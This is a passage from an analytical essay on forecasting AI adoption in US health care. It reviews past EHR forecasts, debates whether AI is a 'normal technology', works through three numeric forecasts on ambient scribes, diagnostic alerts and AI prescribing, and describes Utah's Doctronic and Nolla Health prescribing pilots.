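| Definition | 85% of physicians with EHRs by 2014 (CBO, 2009) | 83%, 74% or 51%, depending on the definition |
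| Use mistaken for benefit | $81 billion saved each year (RAND, 2005) | No evidence of savings on this scale |
| Accuracy mistaken for effect on jobs | No further need to train radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | Record number of training places in 2025 |
| No large error | 52% of physicians with a basic EHR by 2014 (expert panel, 2010) | 51% |
| Too early to score | Most hospitals below Stage 7 until 2035 (2018) | Routine exchange of records still incomplete in 2023 |

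A forecaster can't correct for these errors by always expecting faster or slower adoption, because the Bass forecasts made before the HITECH payments were mostly too low and the later one about patients was much too high. The forecasts are also not fully independent. Eric Ford wrote or co-wrote all five papers that used the Bass model, including the one on Stage 7, so their errors are better evidence about one research group's use of one method than about forecasters in general.

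## How far the record carries over to the AI of 2026

Most of the evidence so far concerns software that did one job and worked only where a hospital or clinic had installed it. Neither limit applies to current language models. How far forecasters should rely on this evidence therefore depends on what held the earlier tools back. Better technology should shorten delays caused by slow computers and retyped data, but it won't by itself change who pays for a tool or who is liable for its mistakes.

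### Why organisations may still set the pace

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, developing products, and people and organisations deciding to use those products. A company can release a better model within months, but a hospital can't retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures that quickly.

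The main historical example is the electric factory. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also required different hiring and training. Similarly, US hospitals that adopted EHRs saw costs fall only in some places and only after about three years.

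Narayanan and Kapoor expect especially slow progress where mistakes have serious consequences, because developers can't let a system learn by trial and error on patients or in traffic. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but it took more than two decades.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the central claim while expecting AI to keep improving quickly. They also criticise people who identify an obstacle and stop there. For example, clinical trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery. The three want researchers to ask whether trials could be faster. This matters for forecasting because an obstacle can shrink on a known date, as the cost of an EHR did when the HITECH payments began.

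People who already have a better tool may not use it. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users were using its more capable reasoning models on a given day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave those figures in August 2025, just after the company released a version that chose the model automatically, and said the shares had risen to 7% and 24%. Habit had slowed the spread of the better models, but OpenAI removed much of the delay by changing a default.

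The health IT record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale more strongly for use than for installation. Electronic records took 20 years to become nearly universal among physicians, which fits that timescale. But the share of hospitals with a language model in the EHR roughly doubled in one year. It's much less clear that clinicians' habits or patients' health changed nearly that fast.

### What is different about current AI

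*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, argues that gradual effects so far don't show that AI is like past technologies, because the effects could be gradual only at first. The objection is fair, since early adoption figures can fit very different later curves. But it leaves open which other cases a forecaster should use, so the practical question is which features of current AI would have changed the outcome for earlier tools.

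The most important difference from earlier systems is probably that the data are already in a computer. Nearly every hospital has an EHR, so software can read laboratory results that MYCIN's users would have had to type. Language models also accept ordinary text. QMR's users had to translate a patient's findings into the program's vocabulary, whereas a current model can work from the physician's note or a recording of the visit.

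One language model can also do many jobs. Extending MYCIN to another kind of infection meant months of work with specialists, and each of the 25 rheumatology systems needed its own medical knowledge. A hospital that has connected a language model to its records can try it on discharge letters one month and referrals the next. Current models can write some of the software that connects them to other systems, whereas no earlier medical program could help with its own installation. But each new use still needs testing and someone who wants it.

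Finally, clinicians and patients can use AI that no hospital has bought. Anyone with a phone can now ask a chatbot, whereas a physician who wanted MYCIN's advice before the internet needed Stanford's computer.

### How quickly people have taken it up

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that no earlier technology spread as fast as AI. Forty per cent of US employees said they used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023. By their account, the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two, and personal computers took 20 years to get from their first buyers to most US homes. They say AI spread quickly because it is useful, it runs on existing devices, and people can use it just by typing or speaking.

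Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the 40% comes from the polling company Gallup. Gallup counted anyone who used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 8% used it daily. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same criticism of an earlier survey, in which about 40% of US adults had used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They add that trying a chatbot costs almost nothing, while a family in the 1980s had to buy a computer. These figures show that people can now start using a technology much faster than before, but not that it takes over their work any faster.

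Appel and colleagues also found that companies using Claude, Anthropic's model, for complex work have to supply it with the right background information, and that some would first have to reorganise their data at considerable cost. Builders of medical software would recognise this problem. An EHR solves part of it for a hospital, but not when another hospital holds the relevant record.

Physicians themselves use AI mostly to look things up. Many use OpenEvidence, a search tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. It's free to verified US clinicians because advertisers pay for it. The company reported about 18 million consultations in December 2025. That is about 18 for each of the roughly one million US physicians, although nurses and other professionals also use the tool.

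OpenEvidence had also claimed in July 2025 that more than 40% of US physicians logged in every day. The daily share is probably lower, because only 39% of physicians in the American Medical Association's early 2026 survey used any AI to summarise research and standards of care. Even so, physicians use OpenEvidence far more than they ever used QMR. They can type one question in a few seconds without describing the whole patient, and no committee has to approve a purchase.

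Patients have adopted AI at least as fast. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health every day. Hospital surveys and EHR logs capture none of this use. The benefit to patients is less certain. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people with a chatbot identified relevant conditions no better than people without one.

A chatbot that people use on their own phones can give information, but it can't add a note to the hospital's record, order a test or issue a valid prescription, because those actions still require permission from a hospital, a regulator or both. AI advice can therefore spread as quickly as consumer software, while AI that acts on patients' care can spread only as quickly as institutions allow.

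### MYCIN's obstacles today

The table lists the problems that MYCIN's builders and evaluators described, with a judgement about how far each one applies to a language model in a US hospital.

| Obstacle for MYCIN | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physicians had to retype results stored on other computers | Mostly gone within a hospital, but not between organisations |
| A consultation took 30 minutes to an hour | Gone |
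| The program ran on a slow, shared research computer | Gone |
| Moving it to another computer meant rewriting it | Mostly gone |
| Specialists had to write and update every rule | Much smaller, though hospitals still need to check new versions |
| Funders were reluctant to pay for more medical knowledge | Gone for developers, but hospitals still earn little from better diagnosis |
| Most physicians were satisfied with their own choices | Remains for advice they didn't request |
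| Legal responsibility was unsettled | Remains |

The obstacles that have disappeared were mostly technical, and those that remain concern motives and responsibility. This favors tools that users already want. An AI scribe faces almost none of the remaining obstacles, because physicians dislike writing notes and still sign the ones it drafts, but a program that tells physicians they may have missed something faces nearly all of them.

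The technical obstacles may have mattered too. QMR removed some of them and still failed, but it never had automatic access to patients' records. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an accurate diagnostic program takes none of the physician's time, so the older record is weakest as a guide to that case.

### Health care as a reference class for other industries

Forecasters often treat medicine as an unusually slow industry and expect others to adopt AI sooner, with good reason. Regulators have to approve some medical software, clinicians can be sued over its mistakes, and the organisation that buys a tool often doesn't receive the savings. A warehouse that installs better scheduling software keeps the savings and needs no regulator's approval.

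But insurers' payments can also make adoption faster than in an ordinary market. The HITECH Act paid for records that many hospitals would have bought later, and Medicare helped spread mammography software that did little for patients. Other industries rarely get such subsidies. Regulation also varies within medicine. Most ambient scribes have not needed FDA approval, which helps explain how they reached most hospitals before the first randomised trials had ended.

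Yu and Talwalkar (2025) compare professions directly in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, though their sample is small. They interviewed 16 people in the United States: six from medicine, four from journalism, two from law and four from public health and welfare. Tools that gather and organise large collections of documents were common in the other fields but less so in medicine. Lawyers, however, were the ones who avoided using AI to tailor messages to particular people. One legal expert said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work.

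The professions therefore don't seem to fall into a single order from fast to slow. In every field, interviewees weighed the consequences they might face if the AI was wrong, and its effects on their workload and on clients or patients. These considerations also explain much of the history of health IT adoption, and a forecaster can ask about them in any industry. But we can't infer how long accountants will take from the 20 years that electronic records took. For ordinary businesses, Bower's survey of how 318 firms adopted 19 technologies is probably a better starting point.

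### Forecast 1: ambient scribes

The three forecasts below illustrate how to use the record. Each range is a judgement meant to contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Readers who disagree with an input can replace it and redo the arithmetic.

Since 73% of hospitals already reported having ambient scribes in 2025, a question about installation would tell us little by 2028. A question about physicians is more useful:

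> In an American Medical Association survey carried out in January and February 2029, what share of US physicians will report using AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes?

The figure was 28% in early 2026. The wording covers a little more than scribes, but keeping it allows a direct comparison. If the association doesn't run the survey within a few months of those dates, the forecaster should cancel the question.

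The association's earlier surveys found 13% in 2023 and 21% in 2024, so use has grown by about six percentage points a year. Basic EHRs spread among physicians at nearly the same rate between 2008 and 2014. Electronic prescribing, the fastest of the record features, gained about 12 points a year. Over three years these rates give

28% + 3 × 6 points = 46%

28% + 3 × 12 points = 64%

Growth in the use of AI scribes could speed up, because most hospitals already have one and physicians report that it makes their work easier. But nobody is paying physicians to adopt scribes as HITECH paid them to adopt EHRs, and radiologists and pathologists have few consultations to record. These factors roughly cancel out. A reasonable central forecast is 50%, with a range of 38% to 65%.

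This still counts a physician who uses a scribe once a month. Clinicians in the two randomised trials with usual-care comparisons used it for about 30% of visits at UCLA and 71% of notes in Wisconsin. If the typical user in 2029 is halfway between, at about 50%, and sees as many patients as other physicians do, AI will draft notes for

0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

or a quarter of visits. The growth rate matters most to the survey question, since each extra point a year adds three points to the result. For the share of visits, frequency of use matters slightly more. Moving it from 30% to 71% raises the estimate from 15% to about 36%, while moving the share of physicians across its whole range raises it only from 19% to about 33%.

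A survey in 2027 or early 2028 that finds adoption at 30% or less would overturn this forecast. It would suggest that most physicians who want a scribe already have one and that the ceiling on adoption is far lower than the forecast assumes.

### Forecast 2: unprompted second opinions on diagnosis

Some diagnostic tools, such as the one at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, display a warning without waiting for the clinician to ask. For the United States, a question about such tools could be:

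> In the AHA's 2028 Information Technology Survey, what share of non-federal acute care hospitals will report using AI that reviews patients' records and, unprompted, shows clinicians diagnoses they may have missed?

The AHA's recent surveys cover related uses but not this one. Forecasters would have to either persuade the association to add a question about it or survey a random sample of hospitals themselves. The definition should exclude models for a single condition, such as sepsis, because most hospitals already have at least one.

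The history of health IT gives two very different base rates for adoption. Separate diagnostic programs almost never reached routine use, while tools built into the EHR did much better. In 2025, 26% of hospitals used AI to summarise charts for transfers, about two years after EHR companies began adding language models. The base rate that applies to a new AI tool depends on whether a major EHR company offers it as part of its product.

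Suppose there is a 50% chance that one will have done so, for general use, by the end of 2027. If it has, 30% of hospitals might report using the tool a year later. If not, 4% might have built or bought their own. The average is

0.50 × 30% + 0.50 × 4% = 17%

with a range of 2% to 40%. The decision by the EHR companies moves this forecast most, because certainty about it would take the average down to 4% or up to 30%.

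Companies have a reason to hesitate, because even a much improved model can give mostly false alerts. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* describes a 2026 study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model at several centres. This version ranked patients by risk much better than the original, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.63 in the Michigan study of the original. But staff still received a great many alerts, and only 13% to 26% of them were correct.

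The same arithmetic applies to second opinions. Suppose clinicians miss an important diagnosis in 50 of every 1,000 visits, and the AI catches 40 of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 10% of the other 950 visits, it produces 95 false alerts. Only 30% of its alerts are then right, and clinicians would soon learn to dismiss them. If the false alarm rate falls to 2%, there are 19 false alerts, 68% of all alerts are right, and clinicians might well keep reading them.

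Better models could therefore matter more here than they did for any earlier kind of decision support. They would help mainly by reducing false alarms, which the usual tests on difficult written cases don't measure because every case has a diagnosis to find. Forecasters would learn more from trials that report how many alerts clinicians received in ordinary work and how many were right.

Even where hospitals have the tool, its reach may be modest. If it covers half the patients at 17% of hospitals, and clinicians respond to about a third of its warnings, as they did on average in published trials of other decision support, then

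0.17 × 0.50 × 0.34 ≈ 0.03

so it would get a response in about 3% of the cases where it could help.

The forecast would be far too low if Epic or another large company switched such a tool on by default. Hospitals would then have to opt out to avoid it, and the jump in the use of ChatGPT's reasoning models shows how much a default can affect use.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing software that issues prescriptions itself, which no earlier program in this history attempted. A 2024 state law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can suspend particular rules for a company while the state monitors the results. The office and the company Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement on 6 January 2026 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

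Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It can't start a new treatment or change a dose. It checks the patient's identity and the earlier prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and passes uncertain cases to a physician. The list of drugs it can renew has about 190 entries and excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

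In October 2026 Utah added a pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI can issue a first prescription. The pilot treats adults with non-severe acne and offers only creams and other skin treatments (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The AI chooses from an approved list, using photographs of the face and answers to set questions. Patients pay from $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

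Both pilots loosen oversight in stages:

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla Health (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | A physician approves every prescription, for 100 patients |
| 2 | A physician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it | The AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them daily, for 500 patients |
| 3 | Physicians check a random sample | Physicians check a sample every week |

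Accounts differ on how long Doctronic's first stage lasts. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says it covers the first 250 patients. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cites a report that physicians will review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which could take many times longer. When the Axios reporter tried to renew a prescription that would normally qualify, the system sent the reporter to a video call with a doctor.

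Early results from Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription refills are reassuring but inconclusive. The state's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says that about three months after the launch, the state had heard of no serious safety incident and had no robust evidence of benefit. In the first five months, the AI generally agreed with physicians, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The pilot was still in its first stage, in which a physician approved every renewal, so it had not yet shown what happens without that approval.

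On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) argued that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a physician reviewed every decision. That argument will not apply to the later stages, when physicians will no longer review every decision.

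A more specific criticism is that Doctronic relies on pharmacy dispensing records rather than the patient's full medical record. Dispensing records show what a pharmacy supplied, but not whether the patient's kidneys have since got worse. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing a blood pressure drug, but the AI can't. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that pharmacists in most states may already give emergency refills from dispensing records alone, and that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because missing information matters most in long-term illness.

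The office decided not to require access to the full record. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note why any patients decline. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and adding questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners.

The memorandum also shows that liability is unsettled. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped many claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot.

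Federal law is a larger uncertainty, because Utah can suspend only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device and so might have needed the FDA's permission. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene in the renewal program. Public Citizen, a consumer group, wants Utah to suspend such systems until someone has reviewed their legality and safety.

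Utah has continued to expand the experiment. The pilots it approved in October include August AI, for renewals, and Expect Fitness, for pelvic floor exercise plans. The new pilots could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026). Two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

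### Forecast 3: AI that prescribes without a doctor's visit

By one definition this forecast has already come true, since Doctronic's patients could renew a prescription without a visit in early 2026. But a physician still approved each one. The question should therefore ask about approval:

> By 31 December 2028, in how many US states will an AI system have issued at least 1,000 prescriptions or renewals that no clinician approved beforehand, according to figures published by the state or the company?

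There is no close precedent, so any base rate is weak. The spread of other state rules on prescribing is one possible comparison. New York's mandate for electronic prescribing took effect in March 2016, but only a few states followed within three years, and most mandates came in 2020 or later. The period from Doctronic's agreement to the end of 2028 is also three years. The use of AI that acts alone has grown slowly elsewhere too. The FDA authorised the first autonomous system for reading retinal photographs in 2018, but there was no separate billing code until 2021.

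Suppose there is an 80% chance that Utah passes the threshold, that two other states then do so as well, and that no state does if Utah fails. The expected number is

0.80 × (1 + 2) = 2.4

A sensible forecast is that zero to six other states will copy Utah. Companies will press them to, and shortages of doctors give them a reason to agree. But Utah isn't typical. Appel and colleagues found that its residents used Claude 3.78 times as much as expected from the state's working-age population, second only to Washington, DC. Other states' medical boards may also resist earlier, now that they know what to expect.

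This forecast depends most on how many states follow Utah. Increasing that number from zero to five raises the expected total from 0.8 to 4.8, while increasing Utah's own chance from 60% to 95% raises it only from 1.8 to about 2.9. Doctronic's 12-month pilot ends in January 2027 and Nolla's one-year pilot ends on 5 October 2027, so the decisions to extend, change or stop them will give early evidence about both inputs.

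Even a success by this measure would affect few prescriptions. Suppose the AI operates in Utah and two average-sized states, with about 5% of the US population between them. If 30% of prescriptions there are of an eligible kind, and patients use the AI for 3% of those, then it issues

0.05 × 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.00045

or fewer than one in 2,000 of the country's prescriptions. If larger states joined, so that the programs covered 20% of the population, and patients used the AI for 10% of eligible prescriptions, the share would still be only 0.6%.

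If the FDA decided to treat these systems as medical devices that need its approval before use, the forecast would no longer hold. That decision could stop every state's program at once, and no company could restart until it had produced evidence that satisfied the FDA.
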